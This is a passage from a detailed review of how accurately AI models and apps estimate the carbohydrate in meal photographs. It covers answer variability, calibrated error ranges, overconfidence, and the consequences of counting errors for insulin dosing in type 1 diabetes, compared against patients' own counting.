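One reader also remarked that nobody should enter 480 g of carbohydrate into an insulin pump if they have never eaten that much. Patients using common sense would notice an error like that, but they are much less likely to notice an estimate of 74 g for a sandwich that contains 40 g.

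### Later models

A follow-up, Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, concludes in its headline that the latest models "still haven't shown they can beat humans at carb counting". That conclusion is about accuracy, not how much the answers vary.

General AI benchmarks now test consistency too. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's new benchmark checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. Wang and colleagues separated the same two sources of variation. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave current models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of them correctly all three times. Many models could solve a similar number of questions at least once in three tries, but the best ones did so far more consistently. Neither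 benchmark is about food, so they indicate only roughly that newer models still vary and that some vary much less than others.

### What averaging can repair

Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error but leaves the bias. If σ is the standard deviation of single answers and n is the number of answers averaged, then:

typical error² = bias² + σ²/n

Take a 60 g meal that a model overestimates by 10 g on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 g:

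| Answers averaged | Random error (g) | Bias (g) | Typical total error (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.0 |

Averaging the first few answers gives most of the possible improvement, but no number of answers brings the error below 10 g. For the cheese sandwich, averaging 510 answers from Claude still gives 28 g, and averaging GPT-5.4's gives 74 g. Averaging one typical answer from each of the four models would give about 40 g, which is correct, but only because one large overestimate happens to cancel three underestimates. Street found that all four models overestimated carbohydrate on average, so combining them would not remove their shared bias.

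Extreme answers affect the median less than the mean. If five answers are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 484 g, the mean is 175 g and the median is 100 g. The answers also have to be independent, so each request should start a new chat, where earlier figures can't influence the new one.

Street advises users to ask three to five times and look at the spread, which he calls the only reliable signal of uncertainty. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but his sandwich example shows that users shouldn't trust an estimate just because the spread is narrow. A few queries can also miss rare extremes. If one answer in twenty is far off, five queries will produce no such answer 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

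Repeating a request with the same photograph does not reduce the effect of the camera angle. In the earlier example, averaging many answers would give about 60 g for photograph A and 72 g for photograph B. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest combining several photographs as well, but warn that this takes the user time and effort. Averaging the results for A and B would give 66 g, but if the meal contained 80 g, this would still be 14 g too low.

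The app Carbetic prompts users to take three photographs of each meal from different angles for a feature labelled "3D scanning". Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* describes an informal test in which the app assessed one cheese sandwich five times. The carbohydrate estimates spanned 6 g, from about 16 to 22 g. Across all the foods in the test, the app underestimated carbohydrate by an average of 38.5%, or 17 g.

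## Error ranges and stated confidence on unfamiliar photographs

The spread of a model's repeated answers shows only random error. A realistic error range must also account for bias, so a developer has to build it from the system's errors on weighed meals. An easier alternative is to prompt the model for a confidence level.

### Building a range from past errors

The developer runs the system on weighed meals that were not in its training data and expresses each error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true weight by the smaller. For a 100 g meal, estimates of 80 g and 125 g both give a ratio of 1.25. The developer then finds k, the 90th percentile of these ratios, which 90% of them do not exceed.

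For each new photograph, the app reports a range from the estimate divided by k to the estimate multiplied by k. If k is 1.35, an estimate of 100 g becomes 74 to 135 g, and an estimate of 400 g becomes 296 to 540 g. The true weight lies inside the range when the error ratio is at most k. This happens about 90% of the time if the system's errors on new meals are similar to its errors on the old ones.

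### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. The developer chooses a score that grows as the estimate gets worse, such as the error ratio, and computes it for n calibration cases that the model has never seen. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, as the cut-off. The range for a new case contains every value whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

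With 99 calibration meals, the cut-off is the 90th smallest ratio. If a new meal comes from the same source, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it does not exceed the cut-off, so the range holds the true weight with a probability of 90%. In general, for an accepted error rate α:

P(true value in range) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. A poor model gets a large k, which makes its ranges valid but too wide to be useful.

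The same method can widen ranges that are too narrow. In the five-meal example from the first section, the app printed a range of 50 kcal either side of each estimate, and the true value fell outside that range by 20, 50 and 100 kcal on three of the meals. For a target of 80%, the position in the list of misses, ranked from smallest to largest, is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, which is the largest miss, 100 kcal. The app would have to add 100 kcal at each end and print a range of 150 kcal either side.

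The guarantee is an average over all cases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give the example of a skin-disease system whose coverage is 90% overall and 92% for white patients, but only 62% for a small minority of black patients. In their own test on skin lesions, coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma. A food app's ranges could likewise reach 90% coverage overall but regularly miss the true value for curries.

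The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A user's kitchen breaks this assumption, because the plates, phone, recipes and portion sizes differ from those in the developer's collection. Mehrtens and colleagues found that a change in the mix of cases was enough to spoil coverage, even with images from the same source. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on the loss of coverage that depends on how much the errors change, which may be less than the inputs change. A new kitchen therefore does not reduce coverage if the system's errors there follow the same pattern as in the calibration cases, but someone has to weigh food in that kitchen to check.

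### A network tested away from home

In *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, Lian (2026) trained DINOv2, an image network from Meta, to estimate the total weight of a dish from one photograph. The training data were 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes from Nutrition5k. Lian compared the network with two vision-language models that had no such training: Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, and gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off.

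The test used three outside collections. ASA24 supplied 1,000 studio photographs of 162 foods in stated portions. ECUSTFD supplied 1,429 pictures, taken from above, of weighed whole foods beside a coin. The Food Portion Benchmark (FPB) supplied 2,034 photographs of Central Asian food, mostly trays holding several items, from five viewpoints. The average errors in grams were:

| Photographs | Trained network | Qwen3-VL-32B | gpt-6-luna | Same guess for every photograph |
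|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 24.8 | 60.3 | 56.5 | 116.4 |
| ASA24 | 67.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 121.2 |
| ECUSTFD | 44.7 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 69.2 |
| FPB | 467.5 | 248.5 | 225.6 | 373.3 |

The network's error on familiar dishes was less than half that of either vision-language model. Its error did not differ clearly from Qwen's on ASA24 and ECUSTFD, and on the FPB trays it did worse than a fixed guess. Mu and colleagues had seen a similar reversal when they moved their own network from Nutrition5k to phone photographs.

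Lian used the typical ratio of estimated to true weight, where 1 means no overall bias, to trace the failure to how the network handled scale. On FPB the ratio was 0.14, so the network typically estimated about a seventh of the food's true weight. The Nutrition5k camera hung at a fixed height, so the network had learned how many grams go with food of a given size in the picture. That rule fails for food photographed from further away. The coins in ECUSTFD support this explanation. When the same object appeared in a wider scene, the network's estimate fell, while Qwen's did not change.

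On ASA24, whose photographs look more like the training pictures, the overall ratio was a reassuring 0.96. The ratios for single foods were far from 1:

| Food | Estimated weight ÷ true weight |
|---|---|
| Fruit yogurt | 0.21 |
| White rice | 0.36 |
| Cream of tomato soup | 0.37 |
| Pita bread | 2.67 |
| Saltine crackers | 3.80 |
| Apple Cinnamon Cheerios | 6.87 |

At these ratios, the network would estimate 150 g of white rice as 54 g, and its 42 g of carbohydrate as 15 g. It would estimate a 30 g serving of crackers as 114 g. It tended to underestimate dense foods and overestimate light, bulky ones, as one would expect if it responds to how much food is visible and not to its density. No single correction helps, because the errors run in both directions. Dividing every estimate by 0.96 left the average error at 68.4 g.

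The network ranked portions of the same food well, with an average correlation of 0.86 between estimated and true order. But simply counting the pixels that showed food gave 0.90.

### What happened to the ranges

Lian gave every estimate a 90% range using the method described above, with k taken from the network's errors on dishes held back during training. For the network trained only on Nutrition5k, k was 1.35. Lian also tested a larger network that had trained on ASA24 photographs of other foods as well, and took k from its errors on both collections. For this network k was 2.07, so an estimate of 100 g had a range of 48 to 207 g. The widths in the table are medians.

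| Photographs | Coverage, k = 1.35 | Width (g) | Coverage, k = 2.07 | Width (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k, validation dishes | 89.8% | 101 | – | – |
| Nutrition5k, test dishes | 91.2% | 95 | 99.2% | 258 |
| ASA24 | 32.1% | 58 | 88.7% | 156 |
| ECUSTFD | 49.3% | 71 | 91.3% | 199 |
| FPB | 0.9% | 28 | 7.0% | 69 |

The first set of ranges worked as intended on familiar dishes and failed everywhere else. The app would print a range the same way for a cafeteria plate and for a tray, so the range would not have warned a user of the failure. The ranges were also narrowest on FPB, because their width is proportional to the estimate. A width of 28 g corresponds to an estimate of about 46 g, while the median test photograph showed 456 g of food.

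Lian points out that these ranges do not have the full conformal guarantee, partly because several photographs can show the same food. This is unlikely to explain the failure, because coverage was correct on the original collection, and taking k from a separate set of dishes gave almost the same results on all three outside collections.

The wider calibration brought coverage back to about 90% on ASA24 and ECUSTFD, but made the typical range on each nearly three times as wide. Ranges for familiar dishes also widened to 258 g, although 95 g had been enough. Coverage on FPB still improved little. If an estimate is a seventh of the true weight, k must be at least 7 for the range to include the true weight, and an estimate of 100 g would then have a range of 14 to 700 g. Another network, with both its training and its k based on FPB photographs, reached only 78.1% coverage on the test trays,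 possibly because the training photographs mostly showed single items.

Medical systems fail in the same way. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that kidney-disease models with a 90% coverage target reached only 22 to 25% on another set of patients. Coverage also failed when Mehrtens and colleagues moved a tissue-image system to new clinics, but recalibrating the system on 1,000 images from those clinics restored it.

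A home cook will not weigh 1,000 meals. A 90% conformal range requires at least nine, since 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, and k is then the worst of the nine ratios. With so few meals, k is unreliable. About 13% of users who did this (0.8⁹) would get ranges that contain the true weight for fewer than 80% of their later meals, even if they kept eating the same kinds of food.

### Recognising an unfamiliar photograph

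A system can detect that a photograph differs from its training pictures. Lian compared each new photograph with the nearest Nutrition5k training dish and flagged the photograph if the two were too dissimilar. This method flagged 1.4% of Nutrition5k test dishes, 95.5% of ASA24 photographs, 74.2% of ECUSTFD and 97.0% of FPB. Within ASA24, however, a photograph's similarity to the nearest training dish was almost unrelated to the size of the error (correlation −0.08).

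*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found much the same in supply-chain data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard checks detected a change in the data for all eight prediction tasks, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the checks did not predict which tasks would have large losses. If such a check detected a change, an app could withhold its usual error range, but it could not calculate the correct range from the check.

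### One labelled photograph of each food

Training on photographs from the new setting reduced the error substantially. Adding ASA24 photographs of other foods to the training set, along with using a larger network, reduced the error on the ASA24 test foods from 67.9 to 42.0 g. Adding FPB photographs reduced the FPB error from 467.5 to 161.7 g. The larger network did not reduce the error without the new photographs.

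For foods known in advance, as in a canteen, Lian tried a correction that needs only one photograph with a known weight. In one example, the network estimated a portion of brown rice at 123 g when its listed weight was 167 g. Lian corrected for three-quarters of that error on a logarithmic scale, multiplying the estimates for the other five portions by (167/123)^0.75 = 1.26. This reduced their average error from 48.7 to 20.7 g.

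Across all the ASA24 test foods, one such photograph per food reduced the error from 42.6 to 28.3 g. A second reduced it only to 27.3 g, and a third to 26.7 g. Scaling the known weight by the area of food in the picture, without the network, gave an error of 48.0 g, so the network still improved the estimates.

This result is probably the best case, because each food's photographs shared a plate, camera angle and lighting, so the same factor suited all of them. Someone who weighs rice once at home and then eats it from a different bowl in a restaurant would probably benefit less. Lian measured only the average error, so the result does not show how much narrower a well-calibrated range could become.

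### Limits of the study

The ASA24 weights are standard values for the stated portion, and nobody weighed the food in the pictures. Half of a small wedge of angel food cake and a quarter of a large one are both listed as 16.975 g, so part of the measured error comes from the labels. The ASA24 pictures are also only 160 pixels square, and the network's fixed input shape distorted both these and the FPB photographs. The true loss of accuracy could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but a seven-fold underestimate is large enough that a substantial loss would probably remain.

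Each test result comes from a single training run, but repeat runs on other photographs gave very similar errors. Larger commercial models, or a vision-language model trained on photographs of weighed food, might do better than the two compared here.

The 24.8 g figure slightly understates the error, because Lian also used those dishes to choose the settings. A random test split understated it more, giving an error of 19.7 g. Nutrition5k often includes several photographs of one plate, taken as food was added, and 84% of the dishes in that split had a near-duplicate in the training set. Published accuracy figures based on random splits of Nutrition5k are suspect for the same reason.

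The main results are for weight, but Lian also had the network estimate calories directly, and its average error rose from 41 kcal on Nutrition5k to 145 kcal on ASA24.

### Asking the model how sure it is

General models like Qwen have no k. Lian asked Qwen to give, with each estimate, the probability that its total was within 50 g of the true weight. Lian also instructed it to consider hidden ingredients and any clues to size, and not to inflate the probability.

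| Photographs | Average stated chance of being within 50 g | Share actually within 50 g |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 74.5% | 60.8% |
| ASA24 | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| ECUSTFD | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| FPB | 73.6% | 19.4% |

Qwen was overconfident on every collection, and by 54 percentage points on FPB. A low hit rate is expected on FPB's heavy trays, because a 50 g margin is much harder to meet on a heavy tray than on a single item. But the photographs show that the trays are heavy, and Qwen's stated chance of meeting the margin was still almost the same as for the cafeteria plates.

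The confidence scores also did not distinguish better estimates from worse ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen's values were between 0.43 and 0.57. The confidence scores in Diabettech's 26,904-query test were similarly uninformative.

Asking for a range instead of a percentage may not help. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave language models written estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that the models labelled 99% certain contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made almost no difference, with coverage of 63% at a stated 90% and 64% at a stated 99%. Conformal adjustment using 500 similar puzzles brought coverage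 close to the stated levels, though it helped that the test puzzles came from the same source as the calibration puzzles. The models were small and are now old, and the puzzles were unrelated to food.

### Stated and internal confidence

A model's written statement of confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. Software can also read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, if the provider makes them available. Several studies from 2026 compare or examine these measures of confidence in vision-language models. None of them concerns nutrition estimates, though two use photographs of food.

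Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had two small open models choose the dish shown in each of 100 photographs from four options, then repeated the test with the photographs degraded in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. On the clean photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for its stated confidence and 0.92 for its internal probability. The second model rarely gave a usable confidence figure, and its internal signal was weaker.

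Both signals failed in very poor light. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence dropped by only 0.03 and its internal probability by 0.06. An app would need to check brightness separately for photographs taken in places such as dim restaurants.

In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), increasing model size from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the average AUROC of the internal signal from 0.80 to 0.98, but that of stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69. An app could therefore judge the reliability of its estimates better by using the internal signal of a larger model. However, naming a dish from four options is much easier than estimating its weight, and a model can assign a high probability to "180" because 180 g is a typical portion.

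Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, offer a partial explanation for why stated confidence is weak. Working mainly with mathematical problems that include pictures, they changed parts of a model's written reasoning and checked whether its confidence changed. In about 40% of comparisons, replacing the description of the picture barely affected the model's confidence. In a version of the model trained further to improve calibration, that share was 82 to 90%. Confidence also did not consistently fall after phrases such as "let me recheck". Such training can make average confidence match average accuracy while individual scores still barely reflect what went wrong in an answer.

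Another approach is to train a separate part of the system to predict its errors. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, did this for carbohydrate, using written meal descriptions and no photographs. One network wrote the estimate, and a second learned to predict the reward that the first would receive. In one version, the reward before scaling was:

reward = exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

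An error of 7.5 g gets a reward of about 0.75 and an error of 30 g about 0.01, so the predicted reward can serve as a confidence score. This score ranked estimates by reliability better than stated confidence or word probabilities did, including on descriptions in five languages that the carbohydrate training had not covered. But in those languages the larger model's average error rose from 10.4 to 24.3 g. A range based on the English errors would have been too narrow, although the score could still help a user decide which estimates to check first.

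## Carbohydrate errors and insulin doses

An error in a carbohydrate estimate passes straight into the insulin dose. The meal-dose formula in the first section needs one more term, because insulin from an earlier dose may still be working:

dose = C / R + (G − T) / S − A

C is the carbohydrate in grams, R the grams that one unit of insulin covers, G the current glucose, T the target glucose, S the fall in glucose per unit, and A the insulin still active, in units. G comes from a sensor or meter, A from the record of earlier doses, and R, T and S from the patient's treatment plan. C is usually an estimate, but the formula treats it as exact.

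Suppose a meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate and an app estimates 90 g. The patient takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, glucose is at target and no earlier insulin is active, so the dose is 9 units instead of 6. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.8 mmol/L, the 3 extra units would lower it by about 8.4 mmol/L more than intended. Glucose that would otherwise have settled at 7 mmol/L cannot fall that far. But the extra insulin covers 30 g of carbohydrate that the meal did not contain, so glucose keeps falling until the person eats, the liver releases enough sugar or the insulin wears off.

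With these settings, each gram of overestimate eventually lowers glucose by S / R, or 0.28 mmol/L:

| Overestimate (g) | Extra insulin (units) | Unintended fall in glucose (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 8.4 |

The number of extra units can be misleading because a unit of insulin lowers blood glucose more in some patients than in others. A small child might need one unit per 30 g of carbohydrate, and each unit might lower glucose by 8.4 mmol/L. The same 30 g error then adds only one unit, but that unit lowers the child's glucose as much as three units lower the adult's.

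### Hours and months

Once rapid-acting insulin is under the skin, it cannot be removed and keeps lowering glucose for several hours. Overestimating the carbohydrate in a meal can therefore cause hypoglycaemia the same afternoon or night. Researchers usually count glucose below 3.9 mmol/L as low and below 3.0 as more serious. Severe episodes can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness.

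Underestimating the carbohydrate in a meal leaves glucose too high afterward. A later insulin dose can usually correct a single high, but underestimating most meals raises average glucose, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels.

The risk of hypoglycaemia depends most on rare large overestimates, such as the answer in Diabettech's 26,904-query test that would have added 11.3 units of insulin. The average error matters more for long-term glucose. An app that underestimates carbohydrate by 12 g at every meal could look consistent and still harm the patient over time.

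A consistent bias can also lead a clinic to set the wrong insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. Suppose an app underestimates carbohydrate by 20%, so that it reports a 60 g meal as 48 g. At 1 unit per 10 g, the patient takes 4.8 units and their blood glucose runs high, so the clinic changes the ratio to 1 unit per 8 g. The patient then takes 6 units for the same meal, which is the right dose. But when they eat a packaged meal with 60 g on the label, the new ratio gives 7.5 units, which is too much. If an app update removed the bias, the patient would take too much insulin at every meal.

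Two observational studies link the accuracy of carbohydrate counting to glucose control over days or months. *Impact of carbohydrate counting on glycemic control in children* (2009) covers 67 children aged 4 to 12. Those whose parents estimated carbohydrate more accurately and more consistently had lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over roughly the previous three months. In *Carbohydrate counting accuracy and blood glucose variability in adults* (2013), Brazeau, Mircescu and colleagues used sensors to track glucose in 50 adults for 72 hours. Adults with larger counting errors had more variable glucose and spent less time between 4 and 10 mmol/L, but counting error explained only about 11% of the differences between them. Neither study can show that counting errors caused the worse glucose control, because people who count carefully probably also take more care with other parts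 of the treatment.

### How much error people tolerate

Researchers have isolated the effect of carbohydrate errors by fixing the insulin dose and varying the meal. In *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*, Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009) gave 31 young people lunches with 50, 60 and 70 g of carbohydrate on three consecutive days, in random order. Each participant took the same dose every day, calculated for 60 g using their own insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. Glucose did not differ between the lunches for two and a half hours, and hypoglycaemia was not significantly more common after the smallest lunch. Glucose was then higher after the 70 g lunch, by up to 1.9 mmol/L at three hours, but it stayed within international targets.

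A second experiment, *In children using intensive insulin therapy, a 20-g variation in carbohydrate amount* (2012), tested an error twice as large. The 34 young participants ate breakfasts containing 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 g of carbohydrate, again with insulin for 60 g each time. After the 40 g breakfast, the chance of hypoglycaemia between the second and third hour was one in three. From two and a half hours onwards, glucose was significantly higher after the 80 g breakfast than after the 60 or 70 g breakfasts.

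Clinicians and researchers now often treat 10 g as an acceptable error, and the two studies reasonably support that figure for an occasional meal. But both studies were small, so the first could have missed a modest rise in hypoglycaemia, and monitoring covered about three hours. The test meals were matched for fat and protein, and the 2009 study also standardised activity, whereas someone at home may combine a 10 g error with a bicycle ride or an already low glucose. The studies also did not test the effect of errors in the same direction at every meal for months.

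*The relationship between carbohydrate and the mealtime insulin dose*, by Bell, King and colleagues, questions whether patients need to count carbohydrate to the gram, since one dose covers a range of carbohydrate. *Accurate Carbohydrate Counting Is an Important Determinant of Postprandial Glycemia*, by Deeb, Al Hajeri and colleagues, puts more weight on accuracy, in children using insulin pumps. The two positions are compatible because an error of 5 g can be harmless while an error of 25 g can be dangerous.

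A single limit on carbohydrate-counting errors may not suit every patient. *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* describes a way to compute a limit for each patient, tested on simulated people who ate 450 meals over 90 days. Glucose after meals stayed acceptable when errors were within a simulated person's limit. When errors fell outside the limit at half or nearly all of the meals, time in range (the share of the day with glucose in the target range, usually 3.9 to 10 mmol/L) fell markedly. Simulated patients do not get ill or skip part of a meal, so the method still needs a trial in real patients.

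### How well people count for themselves

People who count without an app also miss the 10 g mark, often by a lot. This is the best argument for photo estimates, because an app only has to be more accurate than the patient's own estimate would have been. Yao Qin, a computer scientist who has type 1 diabetes and works on AI carbohydrate estimates, is supposed to look up each food and add up the results. She told a diabetes conference that she tends to "skip all this process and just do a random guess", according to AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026).

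The 50 adults in the study by Brazeau and colleagues had lived with diabetes for an average of 21 years. Their estimates still differed from a dietitian's calculation by an average of 15.4 g per meal, or 21% of the carbohydrate, and they underestimated 63% of their meals. Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, reanalysed the same records with the snacks included, 692 meals in all, and sorted the errors by meal size:

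| Carbohydrate in the meal (g) | Average error (g) | Standard deviation (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | +0.5 | 4.8 |
| 20–40 | +0.8 | 10.9 |
| 40–60 | −0.4 | 12.0 |
| 60–80 | −7.0 | 15.7 |
| 80–100 | −10.3 | 21.3 |
| Over 100 | −29.4 | 33.4 |

The line that best fits these errors is:

error = 10.54 − 0.28 × carbohydrate

For every extra 100 g in a meal, the patients' estimates rose by only 72 g. Their estimates tended towards the amount in a typical meal, as did those of the AI models tested in Gothenburg.

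Patients also make extreme errors. One participant overestimated a meal containing between 40 and 60 g of carbohydrate by 70 g, which means 7 extra units of insulin at a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g. The participants' true accuracy may have been worse than reported, because the dietitian worked from their own food diaries and a portion misjudged there would not show up as an error.

Young people do no better. Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024) gave participants aged 12 to 20 a quiz with pictures of 16 dishes before a trial of automated insulin delivery (*Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*). Their carbohydrate estimates had an average error of 23.4 g and were 16.3 g too low on average. This quiz is a fairer comparison with AI than most because the participants saw only pictures. According to Diabetes on the Net, an earlier study found that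 only 23% of young people estimated their daily carbohydrate intake to within 10 g.

### Photo systems compared with patients

*Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* (Rhyner, Loher and colleagues, 2016) compared patients' estimates with those of GoCARB, a research app from Bern, for the same food. The user puts a card of known size beside the plate and takes two photographs, one from directly above and one tilted by 15 degrees. The software detects the plate, separates the foods, assigns each to one of nine broad classes, and reconstructs its shape from the two views. The user can correct wrong boundaries or food classes.

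Nineteen adults with type 1 diabetes each estimated six weighed restaurant meals, first alone and then with the app:

| | Without GoCARB | With GoCARB |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all participants (g) | 27.9 | 12.3 |
| Average error, one extreme participant left out (g) | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Estimates within 20 g | 59% | 81% |
| Average error, small meals (g) | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Average error, large meals (g) | 38.8 | 16.4 |

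One participant overestimated the carbohydrate in every meal, by an average of 158 g. Excluding that person shrinks the app's advantage to about 5 g, which is still statistically significant. However, an average can hide people who make errors this large, and they have the most to gain from help.

The conditions favoured GoCARB. Every plate was round and held three separate foods of kinds the software could recognise. Soup, sandwiches or a shared pizza would have been harder. The software successfully separated the foods automatically on 75% of the plates, so the result also depended on users' corrections.

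*Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (2024) compares two apps, SNAQ and Calorie Mama, with the unaided estimates of 53 people with type 1 diabetes, using 26 meals from a hospital kitchen. Each person estimated the carbohydrate in two meals in three sizes without help, then used SNAQ for one meal and Calorie Mama for the other. SNAQ measures the amount of food with the phone's depth-sensing camera (*App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*). Calorie Mama recognises the food and offers a standard portion, which the user adjusts.

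| | Average error (g) | Standard deviation (g) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients alone | 21.0 | 21.5 | 71 |
| SNAQ | 13.1 | 11.3 | 44 |
| Calorie Mama | 24.0 | 36.5 | 81 |

SNAQ's average error was smaller than the patients' and its errors varied less, while Calorie Mama's average error was slightly larger than the patients'. The difference between the apps fits the earlier evidence that the amount of food is harder to judge than its identity. But the abstract gives P > .05 for SNAQ's comparisons with both the patients and Calorie Mama, so neither difference is statistically significant. SNAQ's average error of 13 g is also still above the 10 g that the young people in the meal studies tolerated.

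### General chatbots tested for diabetes

Johansen and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o with adolescents in mind. They weighed 60 mixed Nordic meals and 60 portions of fruit and vegetables and photographed each from above, once with a card the size of a bank card in the picture and once without. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as an endocrinologist trained in dietetics. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* cites their work as evidence of systematic errors on mixed meals.

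Most of the fruit and vegetable portions held little carbohydrate, so 93% of the estimates made without the card were within 10 g even though the average percentage error was 48%. For mixed meals, 47% of the estimates were within 10 g. The average error was 13.9 g, and 95% of the differences should lie between about −34 and +42 g. At one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, an estimate at either end of that range would make the dose wrong by three or four units. The card did not help, as 43% of the estimates made with it were within 10 g and the average error was 17.5 g.

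The paper contradicts itself on whether ChatGPT tended to estimate mixed meals too high or too low, so only the size of the errors is usable, even though the direction determines which danger a patient faces. The researchers also uploaded each set of pictures in one session, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the title of *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026), a test of calorie estimates with GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4 models, suggests that newer models still make large errors on individual meals.

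An Italian study, *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026), had a more favourable result. It compared the four chatbots with clinicians on 124 breakfasts, lunches, dinners and snacks. Two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist worked out the reference values together from American and Italian food tables. The median reference value was 30.3 g, and the chatbots' medians ranged from 29.3 g for Claude to 30.8 g for ChatGPT. Only ChatGPT was equivalent to the clinicians within 5%. Gemini and DeepSeek were equivalent within 10%, and Claude had the largest underestimate and the widest spread.

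The test gave the chatbots written descriptions, not photographs, so it left out the hardest part of the task, which is working out what is on the plate. It is good evidence that a chatbot can match foods to carbohydrate values when the foods are described to it.

Equivalence also refers to the average difference. Suppose a model is wrong by 8 g on each of 124 meals, too high on half and too low on the other half. Its average error is zero, with a standard error of 8 / √124 = 0.72 g and a 90% confidence interval from −1.2 to +1.2 g. This model would pass, because the interval is within 5% of a 30 g meal, which is 1.5 g. Zagaroli and colleagues also measured the spread of single differences, which is more relevant to dosing and was narrowest for ChatGPT.

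Qin's own project, NutriBench, also uses written descriptions. AJMC reports that her team tested it on over 15,000 meals from 24 countries and that the AI matched or beat dietitians, particularly when the dietitians had no reference tables. The team also simulated how each estimate would affect blood glucose, which most accuracy studies don't do.

A system built for diabetes may do better than a general one. NutriDish, which uses standardized photographs and an object for scale, had an average error of 5.9 g on 150 food items and was clearly more accurate than ChatGPT-5. These were single items, and a dinner usually contains several. If three items had independent errors, each typically 6 g, the typical error for the plate would be about 10 g (6 × √3). If the items shared an error in scale, the plate's error would be larger, up to 18 g.

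### Whether better estimates improve glucose

A more accurate carbohydrate count is only useful if it improves glucose control, and testing that requires a trial in which people eat and take insulin. In *Carbohydrate Estimation Supported by the GoCARB System*, Bally, Dehais and colleagues (2017) tested GoCARB with 20 adults who wore glucose sensors and insulin pumps. Each participant spent one week using GoCARB and one week counting as usual, in random order, and chose all their own insulin doses.

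| | With GoCARB | Usual counting | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time above 12 mmol/L | 15.0% | 18.2% | 0.039 |
| Time from 3.9 to 10 mmol/L | 65.9% | 63.2% | 0.19 |
| Time below 3.5 mmol/L | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of glucose (mmol/L) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.007 |

Time with high glucose fell by about 46 minutes a day. Time in the target range, time with low glucose and the rise in glucose after meals did not change significantly, although better carbohydrate counting should affect the rise after meals first. With nine outcomes and only 20 people, one or two favourable results are weak evidence. The participants had already trained in carbohydrate counting, so the trial may understate the benefit for people who have not.

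The trial offers some reassurance about a carefully built app used by trained people. That reassurance does not extend to a chatbot that takes one picture with no card and no corrections. Later randomised trials have tested SNAQ in adults on automated insulin delivery and, in a pilot, an image-recognition app in young people (Alfonsi, Choi and colleagues, 2020, *Carbohydrate Counting App Using Image Recognition for Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*).

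### What automated delivery can absorb

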